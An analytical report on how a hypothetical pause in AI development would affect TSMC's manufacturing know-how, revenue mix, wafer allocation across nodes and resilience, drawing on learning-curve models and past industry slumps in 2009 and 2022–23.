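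Faster forgetting would make costs rise sooner, but not by more in the long run. If the fab retained only 3% of its know-how each year, as the highest shipyard estimate implies, halving its orders would raise cost by 24% in the first year, but still by 25% in the long run. If it forgot nothing, cost would continue to fall, though more slowly than before the cut.

This calculation includes orders for everything the fab makes with the same process, because engineers can learn about a faulty etching step from phone processors as well as from AI accelerators. If AI chips took up a quarter of a line, losing all the AI orders would put the fab in the first row of the table, as long as the other customers kept ordering.

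The table also leaves out fixed costs. A half-empty fab spreads the cost of its buildings and machines over fewer wafers, so each chip would cost more even if nobody forgot anything. Defect density would therefore be a better indicator of lost know-how during a pause than the cost of a chip.

### Why chips may be different

Lockheed's rate is a doubtful guide to a modern fab. Building an airliner in the 1970s took a lot of manual skill, while much of a fab's know-how is stored in recipes, sensor records and automatic controls, which do not fade when orders fall. If a pause only stopped companies from training new AI models, chipmakers would also still have the existing ones, which could help a new engineer search old records for a similar fault.

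A fab would therefore probably retain more than 61% of its know-how for running an existing process each year. How much more is uncertain, because the records are incomplete and machines need people who can tell when the automatic adjustments have gone wrong. Irwin and Klenow assumed that experience with one generation of chips was worthless two generations later, and they did not estimate how quickly it fades within a generation.

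The steady state in the example is also unrealistic, because chipmakers replace their processes so often. Irwin and Klenow put the life of a memory generation at three to five years, which is too short for experience to level off. The timing of a slump would therefore matter a lot. Suppose a fab plans to run a node at a constant rate for five years and forgets nothing. If orders are half the expected level from the start, the fab will always have made half as many chips as planned, and each chip will cost 25% more to make throughout. If orders halve after three years, the fab will finish with four years' worth of planned output instead of five, and each chip will cost only 7% more to make at the end.

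An AI pause that began as N2's successor entered production would thus damage learning more than one that began two years later. Chipmakers could limit the damage by giving the newest line as many of the remaining orders as possible. Something like this seems to have happened in Japan after 1986, when a trade agreement with the United States led the government to press its chipmakers to produce less memory. Irwin and Klenow estimated that the effect was like raising the firms' costs by about 25% for 64K and 256K chips, but only about 6% for the 1M chip, which the firms were just starting to make.

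When product lives are short, some forgetting is harmless, because a company loses little if its engineers forget the details of a process it is about to retire. If a pause also prevented new nodes, N2 would stay in use longer, and its makers would have more reason to preserve what they knew about it and more time to improve it.

### Keeping a team that learns

If practice with N2 helps little with its successor, phone orders might keep existing chipmaking know-how alive but would do little to prepare anyone to develop the next process. For that purpose, keeping a team that knows how to learn a new process may matter more than keeping any particular recipe.

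Irwin and Klenow's results don't rule out that such a team is valuable. Irwin and Klenow measured whether making more old chips made new chips cheaper, and they gave each firm its own starting cost to allow for advantages such as earlier research. A firm with unusually good engineers would have a low starting cost, which would not raise the estimate of carry-over.

In *Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, Hatch and Dyer (2004) examined why some chipmakers learn persistently faster than others. They found that careful selection and training of staff sped up learning, and that firms with high turnover did significantly worse than their rivals. Surprisingly, hiring people with experience elsewhere in the industry slowed learning. Veterans of other companies arrive with different routines, so this result fits the view of Appleyard and colleagues that the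 ability to bring in a new process belongs to the organisation.

Hatch and Dyer's result is broadly consistent with the finding from the car plant, where absences hardly mattered. A team can cover for a missing member for a day, and it can train a newcomer while most of the others stay, but it has more difficulty when many leave at once. A chipmaker that had dismissed its engineers during a pause also could not expect to recover quickly by recruiting from competitors.

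Staffing decisions could therefore matter more than the volume of orders. A company that lost half its orders but kept its yield engineers, and gave them test wafers and difficult problems to work on, might lose less than the 7% in the worked example.

Cabral and Leiblein's finding about older generations would apply mainly to a company that closed its leading-edge lines while others moved on. When it returned, its latest production experience would be two or more generations old. If a pause held the whole industry at N2, every company still running N2 would have experience of the generation immediately before the next one, however long the pause lasted. But those companies might no longer have anyone who had recently brought a new process into production.

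## Who pays for TSMC's most advanced lines

Making phone and computer chips could preserve TSMC's skills during an AI pause only if customers ordered enough wafers from its newest lines. Revenue is a poor guide to which products use those lines. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing (HPC), the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, and smartphones brought in 21%. But HPC also includes ordinary computers, and AI customers pay TSMC for packaging as well as wafers.

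### Revenue by use since 2020

Smartphones were TSMC's main business in early 2020. They brought in 49% of first-quarter revenue, compared with 30% for high-performance computing (HPC), according to *Apple-TSMC*, a study from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Elsewhere the study gives 46% and 36%, which still puts smartphones first. TSMC's growth rates for 2025 imply that HPC had just passed half of revenue by 2024.

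The split for the most recent quarters comes mainly from TSMC's calls with investors, *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) and *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). HPC's share for the first quarter of 2026 comes from AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*. The split for the third quarter comes from 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese report that includes a transcript of the October call.

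| Quarter | Revenue | HPC share | Smartphone share | HPC revenue | Smartphone revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2020 | $10.3bn | 30% | 49% | $3.1bn | $5.0bn |
| Q4 2025 | $33.7bn | 55% | 32% | $18.5bn | $10.8bn |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9bn | 61% | about 26% | $21.9bn | $9.4bn |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2bn | 66% | 22% | $26.5bn | $8.8bn |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7bn | 68% | 21% | $31.8bn | $9.8bn |

Phone makers pay TSMC nearly twice as much as they did in early 2020, but smartphones' share of its revenue has more than halved because revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, grew tenfold. If the AI orders disappeared, TSMC would still have a larger phone business than when its N5 process entered volume production in 2020.

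### Why HPC overstates AI

HPC includes processors for PCs, tablets and ordinary servers. Among them are Apple's M-series chips for Macs and iPads, which Kundojjala and colleagues estimate were worth $4.9 billion to TSMC in 2025. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, told investors in January 2026 that AI accelerators had brought in a "high-teens percent" of 2025 revenue. HPC as a whole brought in 58% of that year's $122 billion. If the accelerators' share was 18%, they brought in about $22 billion and the rest of HPC brought in about $49 billion.

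Part of that $49 billion also depends on AI. A data centre full of accelerators needs ordinary processors to direct the work and network chips to connect the machines. Wei said in July that AI agents were reviving demand for such processors, and that nearly all the companies designing them were TSMC's customers. A pause would therefore have put between 18% and 58% of TSMC's 2025 revenue at risk.

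Accelerators' share of TSMC's revenue is certainly higher now. If HPC revenue from everything except accelerators has stayed at its 2025 average of about $12 billion a quarter, accelerators supplied about $20 billion of TSMC's $46.7 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or roughly 42%. In July, an analyst asked Wei whether TSMC was spending more on new capacity because of AI in data centres, AI in other devices or more expensive machines. Wei replied, "It's all AI related, everything."

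### How many wafers AI chips used in 2025

Engineers learn from processing wafers, regardless of how much the customer pays for them. The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's output of advanced wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest designers of AI accelerators.

The estimate of wafer supply starts from the revenue that TSMC reports for each node. N3 brought in about $8.0 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which is about 400,000 wafers at an estimated $20,000 each. TSMC has around 90% of the world's capacity at these nodes, so worldwide output of N3 wafers was about 445,000. The same calculation for N5 gives about 640,000.

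For the demand side, Epoch AI estimated how many accelerators each company sold, mostly from financial accounts. It added chips that Nvidia and AMD had made but not yet sold, including some that American export rules had stranded. It then moved the totals back by some weeks, because a fab finishes a processor well before anyone sells the completed accelerator. Finally it converted chips into wafers:

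wafers = chips ÷ (processors per wafer × processor yield × packaging yield)

The formula includes packaging yield because when packaging fails, a good processor is usually lost too. In an invented example, a million single-processor accelerators would need about 24,500 wafers if each wafer held 60 processors, the processor yield was 70% and the packaging yield was 97%. Many of Epoch AI's inputs are uncertain, so it ran the calculation many times with values drawn from plausible ranges and reported the median result.

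For their 2025 chips, the four designers used only about 12% of the wafers made at 3 to 5 nanometres, but over 90% of the HBM and CoWoS. Epoch AI's more detailed account of its method gives slightly lower figures of about 10% of the wafers, 90% of the HBM and 87% of the CoWoS. The wafer percentages differ mainly because the first is based on a supply of 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, and the second on quarterly estimates that add up to about 3.8 million. In both versions, the four companies used about 400,000 wafers.

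These estimates are probably a little low. Epoch AI couldn't see Google's and Amazon's inventories, and it counted only accelerators, not the other processors and network chips in AI data centres. But only a very large error would change the conclusion for 2025, because Epoch AI thinks Apple alone probably used more N3 wafers that year than all four AI designers combined.

The cost estimates help explain why AI appeared to make up a larger share of TSMC's revenue than of its wafer production. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $7.0 billion on processor wafers in 2025 and $8.3 billion on CoWoS packaging. More than half of this money paid for packaging, from which engineers learn little about making transistors.

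### The move to N3

AI's share of N3 rose steeply in 2026. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), also from SemiAnalysis, estimated in March that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

The difference from Epoch AI's 12% comes partly from what each group counted. Epoch AI combined N3 with N5, which was still the larger of the two in 2025. Chiam and colleagues looked at N3 alone and also included the general-purpose processors and network chips in AI data centres.

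The rest of the difference is real change. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators use a version of N5, and its next family, Rubin, uses N3. Google and Amazon have also moved their newest accelerators to N3, as AMD had already done. Phone makers are moving their best processors from N3 to N2, which raises AI's share of the remaining N3 production. Chiam and colleagues add that the shortage of N3 wafers is speeding up the phone makers' move, because TSMC gives AI customers priority over makers of consumer electronics.

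The learning formula can turn these shares into estimates of how losing every AI order might affect know-how in the long run. For the earlier example of a fab with constant output and a 20% learning rate, the estimates are as follows.

| Lines | AI's share of wafers | Long-run rise in cost from lost learning |
|---|---|---|
| N3 and N5 in 2025 (Epoch AI) | 12% | 4% |
| N3 in 2026 (Chiam and colleagues) | just under 60% | about 34% |
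| N3 in 2027, forecast (Chiam and colleagues) | 86% | about 88% |

The figures for 2026 and 2027 are too pessimistic because they are based on the assumption that the fab needed all of its AI orders to reach its present skill. TSMC did most of its learning on N3 without them. N3 chips began shipping in 2023 for phones and PCs. The first version had yield problems, and yield improved with a simpler version that used fewer EUV layers. AI accelerators arrived in large numbers only after sales of consumer products had paid for this work.

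If AI takes 60% of N3 wafers in 2026, losing those orders would shrink N3 production only to about its 2024 level, when the node was already a commercial success. TrendForce's *TSMC’s 3nm Reportedly to Overtake 5nm as Top Revenue Node in 2H26* (2026) cites estimates that TSMC was starting 150,000 N3 wafers a month in the first half of 2026 and would reach 180,000 early in the fourth quarter. That suggests about 1.9 million for the year. Phones and other products would take nearly 800,000 of those, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of TSMC's entire N3 output in 2024.

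If the forecast is right, few phone orders may be left on N3 by 2027. But many of them will have moved to N2, where they do more to preserve leading-edge skill. Customers that stay on N3 probably won't get all the wafers they want while the AI boom lasts, so TSMC would still have some unfilled orders if the boom stopped.

TSMC can also move work between nodes. It has been converting N5 machines to make N3 wafers, and it shares capacity among N7, N5 and N3. In a slump, it could similarly close part of an older line and keep a newer one busy.

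### Would the fabs go idle?

The consulting firm Deloitte thinks a fall in AI demand would have little effect on most chip factories and "likely wouldn’t mean that fabs go idle". In its 2026 industry outlook, Deloitte expects AI chips to bring in about half of all chip revenue that year but to take up only a small part of manufacturing capacity. As evidence, it notes that chip revenue grew by an expected 22% in 2025 but shipments of silicon wafers by only about 5%.

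Deloitte also stresses that AI chips are few, with under 20 million in 2026 compared with 1.05 trillion chips of all kinds sold in 2025. It calls this roughly 0.2%, but its own numbers give about 0.002%. The comparison is of very little use for understanding the leading edge, because the average chip sold for 74 cents and most of the trillion came from older lines that could not make an N2 processor.

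AI chips are also very large. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a quarter of the N3 wafers planned for smartphones in 2026, about 109,000 wafers, would yield 0.7 million more Rubin accelerators if used for them instead, which is about six per wafer. At a defect density of 0.1 per cm², a wafer would yield about 640 phone processors of 1 cm² each, so each Rubin uses as much wafer capacity as about a hundred phone processors.

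Deloitte reports that the leading AI chipmaker has secured about 800,000 wafers for 2026 and has roughly 80% of the market. At that share, the whole market would need about a million wafers, or 29% to 31% of the 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced wafers that Epoch AI estimated for 2025. Losing 30% of orders would be painful, but by the learning formula it would raise costs by only about 12% in the long run.

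The 800,000 may well be packaging wafers, since TSMC also builds CoWoS packages on silicon wafers. Epoch AI's figures for CoWoS capacity at the end of 2025 and 2026 imply a total of about a million wafers for 2026, almost exactly the number Deloitte's figures require. In 2025 the four big designers used about three processor wafers for every four packaging wafers. At that ratio, a million packaging wafers would go with about 740,000 processor wafers, or 22% of the 2025 supply.

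Deloitte therefore seems right about advanced lines as a whole, but its argument is weaker for N3, where more than half of the output now goes to AI. Deloitte itself makes an exception for companies that produce certain packaging, memory, power and communications chips. Phone orders would do least to preserve the skills involved in packaging and memory.

### How Apple paid for early yield learning

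A new node needs a customer willing to order huge numbers of chips while many of them still fail. For more than a decade that customer has been Apple. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, TSMC committed $10 billion in 2013 to build 20-nanometre capacity for a single buyer. Morris Chang, TSMC's founder, later said, "I bet the company, but I didn’t think I would lose." A TSMC team worked around the clock on yield, and phones with Apple's first processor from these lines went on sale in 2014.

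Apple's yearly spending at TSMC rose from $2 billion in 2014 to $24 billion in 2025, about a fifth of TSMC's revenue. But Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that Apple took more than half of the output at nearly every node launch since 20 nanometres, and close to all of it at some. They conclude that Apple in effect paid for the yield learning at every major step.

Apple's timetable helped TSMC as much as its money did. Apple sold about 200 million iPhones a year and wanted a better processor each autumn. TSMC knew Apple's orders about three years ahead, so it could build a fab for a new process with some confidence that it would be full. Apple also placed hundreds of engineers at TSMC's headquarters to fit its designs to each new process. From 2005 to 2009, before it had such a customer, TSMC spent an average of $2.4 billion a year on buildings and machines. From 2019 to 2022 it spent $98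 billion, or about $24.5 billion a year.

Phone processors suit a new node because they are small. At the N3 price of $20,000 a wafer, and ignoring waste at the wafer's edge, a working 1 cm² phone chip would cost about $47 at a density of 0.5 defects per cm² and $31 once the fab had reduced the density to 0.1. A phone maker can accept the higher cost for a few months. A working 8 cm² AI chip would cost over $12,000 at a density of 0.5 and about $500 at 0.1. For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that a complete Nvidia H200, including its memory and packaging, costs about $3,500 to manufacture.

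The simple yield formula exaggerates this difference, but the difference is still large. Small chips also help engineers locate defects on a faulty wafer more precisely. If nearly all of 88 large chips fail, engineers learn little about where the defects are, but with 700 small chips they may see that the failures form a ring or a stripe.

AI accelerators have usually stayed a node or two behind phones, partly because large chips are too expensive to make while a new node's defect rate is high. Phone customers pay for production during that period, and AI companies move to the node later. A pause that removed the AI companies would therefore leave TSMC with the customers that have usually paid for the hardest part of learning to manufacture on a new node.

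AI companies could take over as first customer. They have plenty of money, and they can divide a large processor into several smaller pieces and join them in the package. AMD, for example, is making the computing pieces of its MI400 accelerator on N2 and other parts on N3. Kundojjala and colleagues think two companies, Apple and Nvidia, can now afford to finance TSMC's next processes. After a pause there might be only one, as there was until a few years ago.

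### N2, A16 and A14

N2 accounted for only 3% of TSMC's wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple will take 48% of N2, which would be the first time in a decade that it has taken less than half of a new node.

If AI companies took all of the 52% that Apple does not and then stopped buying, N2's long-run cost would be about 27% higher by the learning formula. That is an upper limit, because other makers of phone and PC processors are also moving to N2. Apple's 48% is its share of N2 and A16, a later version of N2, combined. If Apple does not use A16, its share of N2 alone must be higher.

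A pause would threaten TSMC's A16 process most. A16 delivers power through the back of the wafer, which leaves more room on the front for signal wires. Kundojjala and colleagues describe it as a process for power-hungry high-performance computing chips and say phones will skip it. But Taiwanese reports collected by TrendForce in September 2026 list Apple and Nvidia among the first expected customers. If phones do skip A16, losing AI orders would leave it with few buyers, and TSMC's engineers would get much less practice with delivering power this way. Intel could preserve some of the skill, since it already uses a similar method to make PC processors.

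Phones become important again with A14, TSMC's next full node, which the company expects to put into volume production in 2028. TSMC designed A14 for both phones and HPC, with a separate version that delivers power from the back of the chip. Kundojjala and colleagues forecast that Apple will take 67% of it. These shares are projections from a private model, and forecasts for 2028 made in January 2026 may already be out of date. But TSMC reports strong interest from phone customers, so A14 has a market outside AI.

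Much of the work on A14 is already complete. Wei said in July that TSMC needs five to seven years to develop such a process, build capacity for it and reach large-scale production. By that month, test memory circuits made with A14 were yielding close to 90%. If a pause began in 2027, A14 would be near the end of its development, and its engineers would already have most of the experience that comes from bringing up a new process. The node after A14 would be at greater risk, because TSMC would have to decide whether phone customers alone justified several more years of spending.

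### TSMC without its HPC customers

TSMC earned $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 66% of it from HPC customers, which include PC makers. If it lost all of them, it would still earn about $13.7 billion a quarter, or $55 billion a year. An AI pause would do less damage than this, since people would still buy laptops and companies would still run ordinary servers.

Adding back Apple's M-series chips at their 2025 level brings the total to about $60 billion. Adding back everything in HPC except accelerators, also at the 2025 level, gives about $104 billion. This second total is too high, because some of those processors and network chips go into AI data centres. The table compares these amounts with TSMC's research budget, which Kundojjala and colleagues put at over $8 billion in 2025.

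| Customers remaining | Revenue per year | Share needed for $8bn of research |
|---|---|---|
| No HPC | $55bn | 15% |
| No HPC except Apple's M-series | $60bn | 13% |
| All except AI accelerators | about $104bn | 8% |
| All, at the Q2 2026 rate | $161bn | 5% |

Even in the harshest case, TSMC would have about as much revenue as it did from 2019 to 2022, when it brought N5 into volume production and finished developing N3. Its annual revenue rose from about $35 billion to about $76 billion over those four years and averaged about $53 billion. Its research budget is larger now than it was then. TSMC says it spent $30 billion on research over the five years to 2025, an average of $6 billion a year.

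The comparison makes the present look somewhat better than it is, because prices have risen since 2019 and each node costs more than the one before. TSMC says that equipment for a given amount of output costs substantially more at N2 than at N3, and will cost more still at A14.

The change would also be hard on TSMC because it had prepared for growth. The company plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion on buildings and machines in 2026, more than its annual revenue would be without HPC. Most of that spending adds capacity TSMC would no longer need, but it could not cancel every machine order or recover what it had spent on half-built fabs.

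TSMC could survive the change, though. Its operating margin was 60.3% in the second quarter, so running the company cost about $16 billion. If revenue fell to $13.7 billion and TSMC cut nothing, it would lose about $2.3 billion a quarter, or $9 billion a year. Part of the $16 billion is depreciation, an accounting charge for machines it has already bought. According to 张, TSMC held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, so it could keep its process engineers for years if its managers chose to.

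It is less certain whether they would choose to. Shareholders might ask why a company with shrinking sales needed a new node every two or three years. Chiam and colleagues consider the phone and PC markets saturated, with little room for growth in the number of devices sold or the value of their chips. Apple could respond to higher wafer prices by keeping each processor design for longer. TSMC might then introduce new nodes less often without losing the know-how to run its existing ones.

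### What a pause would do for phones and PCs

The phone and PC markets would probably be healthier during a pause, because the AI boom has been hurting them. Memory makers have shifted much of their capacity to HBM and memory for AI servers, which has made ordinary memory scarce. Deloitte reports that consumer memory prices roughly quadrupled between September and November 2025. Phone and PC makers had to pass on the cost, and TSMC told investors in July and October 2026 that expensive components were holding back its consumer markets.

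In its outlook, Deloitte expects phone and PC sales to fall in 2026 as a result. In March, Chiam and colleagues estimated that consumer shipments would probably fall 10% to 15% that year, and reported that HBM was taking up most new DRAM capacity.

Their figures also suggest how much memory a pause could free. They estimate that a 25% fall in consumer shipments would free about 7% of global DRAM demand in 2026, equal to nearly 80% of the demand for HBM. This implies that HBM makes up about 9% of all DRAM, measured in bits. Each bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary memory, so if makers moved all of that capacity back to ordinary memory, they could increase its supply by more than a quarter. AI servers also use a great deal of ordinary memory, some of which a pause would free.

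Cheaper memory would bring back some phone and PC buyers, but their purchases could not replace the AI companies' spending. Reversing a 15% fall would raise phone shipments by about 18%. If TSMC's smartphone revenue rose by the same proportion from the third quarter of 2026, it would gain about $1.7 billion a quarter. Its revenue from high-performance computing (HPC) was nearly $32 billion in that quarter. A pause might also cause a wider slump by ending an investment boom, and some people would then put off buying a phone even at a lower price.

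Much of the recovery would also benefit older production lines. Higher memory prices hurt sales of budget phones most, according to a Register report cited by Deloitte, and these phones rarely contain the newest processors. TSMC's own smartphone revenue averaged about $9.3 billion a quarter in the first nine months of 2026, up from $8.8 billion in 2025. Its leading-edge lines depend mostly on buyers of expensive phones, who have kept buying despite the memory shortage.

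## How chipmakers and toolmakers came through past slumps

An ordinary slump is the closest precedent for an AI pause. Chip orders have collapsed several times, and there are good records of what happened to TSMC's output, staff and new processes in two of those slumps, in 2008–09 and 2022–23. After both, TSMC could still run its existing lines and bring in new ones. The companies that make its machines had a much harder time in 2009, and a pause would probably hurt them more than it would hurt the fabs.

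### TSMC in 2008 and 2009

As the financial crisis spread in late 2008, makers of phones and computers nearly stopped ordering chips. TSMC (2009) reported that its revenue in the first quarter of 2009 was 54.8% lower than a year earlier. In TSMC's *Q1 FY2009 Earnings Call Transcript* (2009), Lora Ho, the finance chief, said that revenue had fallen since the previous quarter by 54% for computer chips, 37% for communications chips and 34% for consumer electronics chips. She also said that utilisation, the share of capacity in use, had dropped below 40%.

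Shoppers had cut back far less. Rick Tsai, then TSMC's chief executive, told the same investors that Americans bought only about 8% less electronics in late 2008 than a year before. Shipments of electronics fell about 10%, shipments of chips about 20%, and shipments from foundries 30% to 40%. Each company in the chain was using up its stock, so it cut its orders by more than its own sales had fallen, and orders came back once stocks ran low.

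TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2010) gives most of the figures below. It counts all wafers as if they were 8 inches (200 mm) across.

| Quarter | Wafers shipped | Capacity | Shipments as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2008 | 1.53m | about 2.48m | 62% |
| Q1 2009 | 0.89m | 2.50m | 36% |
| Q2 2009 | 1.97m | 2.48m | 79% |
| Q3 2009 | 2.45m | 2.44m | 100% |
| Q4 2009 | 2.43m | 2.53m | 96% |

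In six months TSMC raised its shipments 2.7-fold with almost the same machines. It could hardly have done so if its engineers had forgotten how to run the processes. Its gross margin for the year even rose slightly, to 43.7%, because of lower costs and a favourable exchange rate.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because in theory very little forgetting should happen in so short a time. Suppose TSMC forgot as fast as Lockheed did, keeping 61% of its experience each year, and had been running steadily at its average rate for the first nine months of 2008. Under the learning formula, the two bad quarters would have cut its stock of experience by about 11% and raised its costs by about 4%. Swings in exchange rates and prices would hide a change of that size.

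### Layoffs and the return of Morris Chang

In the 2001 slump, TSMC froze hiring but dismissed nobody at its own plants, according to the Taipei Times (2001). Its American subsidiary WaferTech laid off 324 people that year and began recalling some of them in November. The Taipei Times (2009) reported that as many as 1,000 TSMC employees had lost their jobs since January of that year under a programme called "survival of the fittest". Many said managers had marked them down for taking sick leave or maternity leave.

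De Maesschalck (2009), in *TSMC*, quotes the company as giving a lower figure of several hundred dismissals since late 2008. TSMC gave more than 200 of those people certificates saying that it had let them go because business was bad, and agreed to extra severance pay. Even 1,000 people would have been only about 4% of its staff.

In May Morris Chang, TSMC's founder and chairman, invited all the laid-off employees back and called the dismissals "regrettable actions" (Shen, *TSMC chairman asks all laid-off employees to return*). TSMC (2009) announced that Chang would become chief executive again on 12 June and that Tsai would move to a new division for solar power and lighting. Chang insisted that Tsai's move was not a demotion. CENS, a Taiwanese news service, reported that critics blamed Tsai for the layoffs and for the late arrival of the 40-nanometre process, then the company's newest.

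Tsai deserves some of the credit that Chang often gets for investing through the slump. TSMC said on the call at the end of April, when Tsai was still in charge, that it was already hiring 30% more process research engineers. Builders had never stopped work on its newest fab. Fudzilla's *TSMC hiring hundreds of boffins to R&D department* reports that the company was recruiting hundreds of researchers during a general hiring freeze and within days of dismissing another 200 people.

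Chang then increased TSMC's capital spending. The company had planned to spend $1.5 billion on buildings and machines in 2009 but spent $2.67 billion, most of it in the second half. CENS's *TSMC Issues Bullish Biz Forecasts* (2010) put the 2010 budget at $4.8 billion, with 94% of it for leading-edge processes. Research spending ran about 18% below the 2008 rate in the first half of 2009, but the full-year total was 21.6 billion Taiwan dollars, almost the same as in 2008. For 2010 the company budgeted 27 billion Taiwan dollars for research, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged Morris Chang*.

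TSMC's workforce also grew, from 22,843 employees at the end of 2008 to 24,466 a year later, according to its annual report (TSMC, 2010). The number of professionals, the category that includes most engineers, rose 12%. In May 2010, *Taiwan's Chipmakers Embrace Bold Expansion Plans Amid Robust Market Recovery* (Liu, 2010) described an industry that could not add capacity fast enough.

### New processes during the 2009 slump

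Only the 40-nanometre process was in visible trouble. TSMC began mass production with it in 2008, and by mid-2009 reports of low yield were alarming Nvidia and AMD, as DIGITIMES's *40nm crisis* recounts. The slump may have made this worse, since TSMC trimmed its 40-nanometre research in the first quarter. But the process was also hard in itself, partly because it used a new and fragile insulating material between the wires, and TSMC kept it well funded, with more than 70% of the investment planned for 2009 going to expand it. Tsai said in April that engineers had found the cause of the low yield and put fixes in place on the production line. By the last quarter, chips made with the process brought in 9% of wafer sales, up from 1% in the first.

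TSMC kept developing its next node through the worst months of the slump. It made its first working 28-nanometre test memories early in 2009, when almost two thirds of its capacity was idle, and began volume production with the process in 2011.

During the recovery, TSMC also developed CoWoS, a packaging technology that AI companies later came to depend on. Chang persuaded Shang-Yi Chiang, who had led TSMC's research until 2006, to come back in 2009. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Shang-Yi Chiang* (2022), Chiang recalls asking for 400 engineers and $100 million of equipment to work on packaging, and getting immediate approval. Nvidia liked CoWoS but would not buy it, and the only early customer, Xilinx, ordered 50 wafers a month. "I became a joke in the company," Chiang says. A determined management with money can evidently keep a skill going for years with almost no orders.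 But such backing does not guarantee success. In the same interview, Chiang describes his other 2009 project, to overtake Intel's transistors, which had the same backing and failed.

### The slump of 2022 and 2023

The next big fall in demand hit the leading edge directly. During the pandemic, people had bought phones and computers sooner than they otherwise would have, and afterwards they bought fewer. *AI Capacity Constraints* (Patel, Xie and Wong, 2023) reported in July 2023 that utilisation of TSMC's N5 process, which had entered volume production only three years earlier, had fallen below 70%. TSMC reported that its wafer shipments, in 12-inch (300 mm) equivalents, fell from 15.3 million in 2022 to 12.0 million in 2023 and recovered only to 12.9 million in 2024. This slump was shallower than the one in 2009 but lasted much longer.

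TSMC nevertheless ended 2023 with more employees than it had a year earlier, and it kept introducing new nodes. It started volume production of N3 in the last days of 2022, just in time to meet its target, so N3's difficult first year fell in the middle of the slump. N2 followed in late 2025, as TSMC had promised in 2022. Engineers did much of the work on N2 while the older lines were short of orders, so if two lean years had damaged TSMC's ability to develop a process, the damage should have appeared in N2. Yet N2 had a lower defect density than its predecessors at the same stage.

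The slump's lasting damage was to capacity. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out that TSMC's capital spending fell in both 2023 and 2024, just as AI companies began buying chips in large quantities. A new fab takes two to three years to build, so the spending cuts led to a shortage later. Restarting AI development after a pause would probably bring a similar delay, even if every engineer had stayed at work.

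Memory makers cut much deeper because nearly all of them were losing money. Micron, the largest American one, reduced the number of wafers it started by about 20% in late 2022 and by nearly 30% by mid-2023. It also cut about 15% of its staff. SK Hynix halved its investment, and Samsung, which had waited longest, cut its output in April 2023.

Micron slowed the introduction of its newest DRAM process and postponed the next one from 2024 to 2025, when it delivered the first samples. The cuts therefore delayed a new process by about a year, but there is no sign that Micron lost the ability to run its older ones.

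AI orders, however, filled some of the idle capacity. Patel and colleagues found that Nvidia was buying N5 wafers well before it could package them and storing them, almost finished, at TSMC. The CoWoS and HBM lines had no spare capacity after the first quarter of 2023. In a pause, orders for phone chips would have to fill the lines that AI had left empty.

The wider recovery depended even more on AI. Market analyst Malcolm Penn attributed almost all the growth in chip sales to AI and thought the rest of the industry was still in recession (van Gerven, 2025, *False dawn*). He did not expect the number of chips sold to grow properly again before 2027. So the years after 2023 do not show how fast TSMC would fill its production lines if only phone and computer makers were buying.

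### Fabs that stopped completely

In both slumps TSMC's lines ran slowly but kept running. Two accidents in 2021 show what a full stop involves.

In February 2021 a winter storm in Texas cut the power to Samsung's fab in Austin. The power was off for only a few days, but the fab needed about six weeks to return to normal output. Samsung told investors that the stoppage affected about 71,000 wafers and cost it 300 to 400 billion won, roughly $300 million. A month later a fire damaged 23 machines at the Naka plant of Renesas, a Japanese maker of chips for cars. Only about 5% of the clean room on the affected floor burned, but soot spread through the rest. Renesas restarted production after four weeks and needed another ten to get back to full capacity.

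Both fabs lost partly finished wafers and time. Before a line can make chips for sale again, engineers have to clean it, check every machine and run test wafers to confirm that each step is still within tolerance. In Austin and Naka, the people who did this had been running the same machines a few weeks earlier, and Renesas could borrow help from its suppliers and customers. Six to fourteen weeks is therefore close to the minimum for a restart. A leading-edge line has more steps than either fab had, and a company restarting a line that had been idle for three years would first have to find many of its former workers again.

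That gives a chipmaker good reason never to switch a line off. Running it at a third of capacity, as TSMC did for one quarter, is expensive, but it avoids a restart and gives the engineers something to study.

### How far these slumps resemble a pause

In one respect, the 2009 slump was harsher than a pause would be, because every group of customers cut orders at once and TSMC as a whole fell to 36% of capacity. A pause would remove orders from AI companies but not from phone and computer makers, so among TSMC's large lines, only N3 might fall close to 36%.

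In every other respect the past slumps were gentler than a pause would be. The deep part of the 2009 slump lasted about six months. It came mostly from companies using up their existing stock, so orders had to resume once the stock ran out. If governments forbade large training runs, AI chip orders would fall because nobody had a use for the chips, and they would not recover until the policy changed.

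The people in charge also expected recovery. In June 2009 Chang compared the crisis to a Greek tragedy in several acts, according to a Financial Times article reproduced on the blog VPM Campus Photo (2009). "In the end, there must be a third act: recovery," Chang said. Hiring researchers and ordering machines made sense for anyone who believed that. A pause with a known end date might encourage the same investment, but an open-ended pause would not, at least for anything that only AI companies buy. We can't tell from either slump how managers would behave in an open-ended pause.

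The record covers at most two years of weak orders. It supports some confidence that TSMC could run its existing lines and finish the node it was already developing during a pause of about that length. Forecasts for a longer pause have to be based on how the industry works, and the companies that supply the fabs matter as much to those forecasts as the fabs do.

### Why toolmakers are more exposed

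A fab earns money from all the chips it makes, but a toolmaker earns most of its money when fabs expand. A modest fall in demand for chips can therefore wipe out most of a toolmaker's orders.

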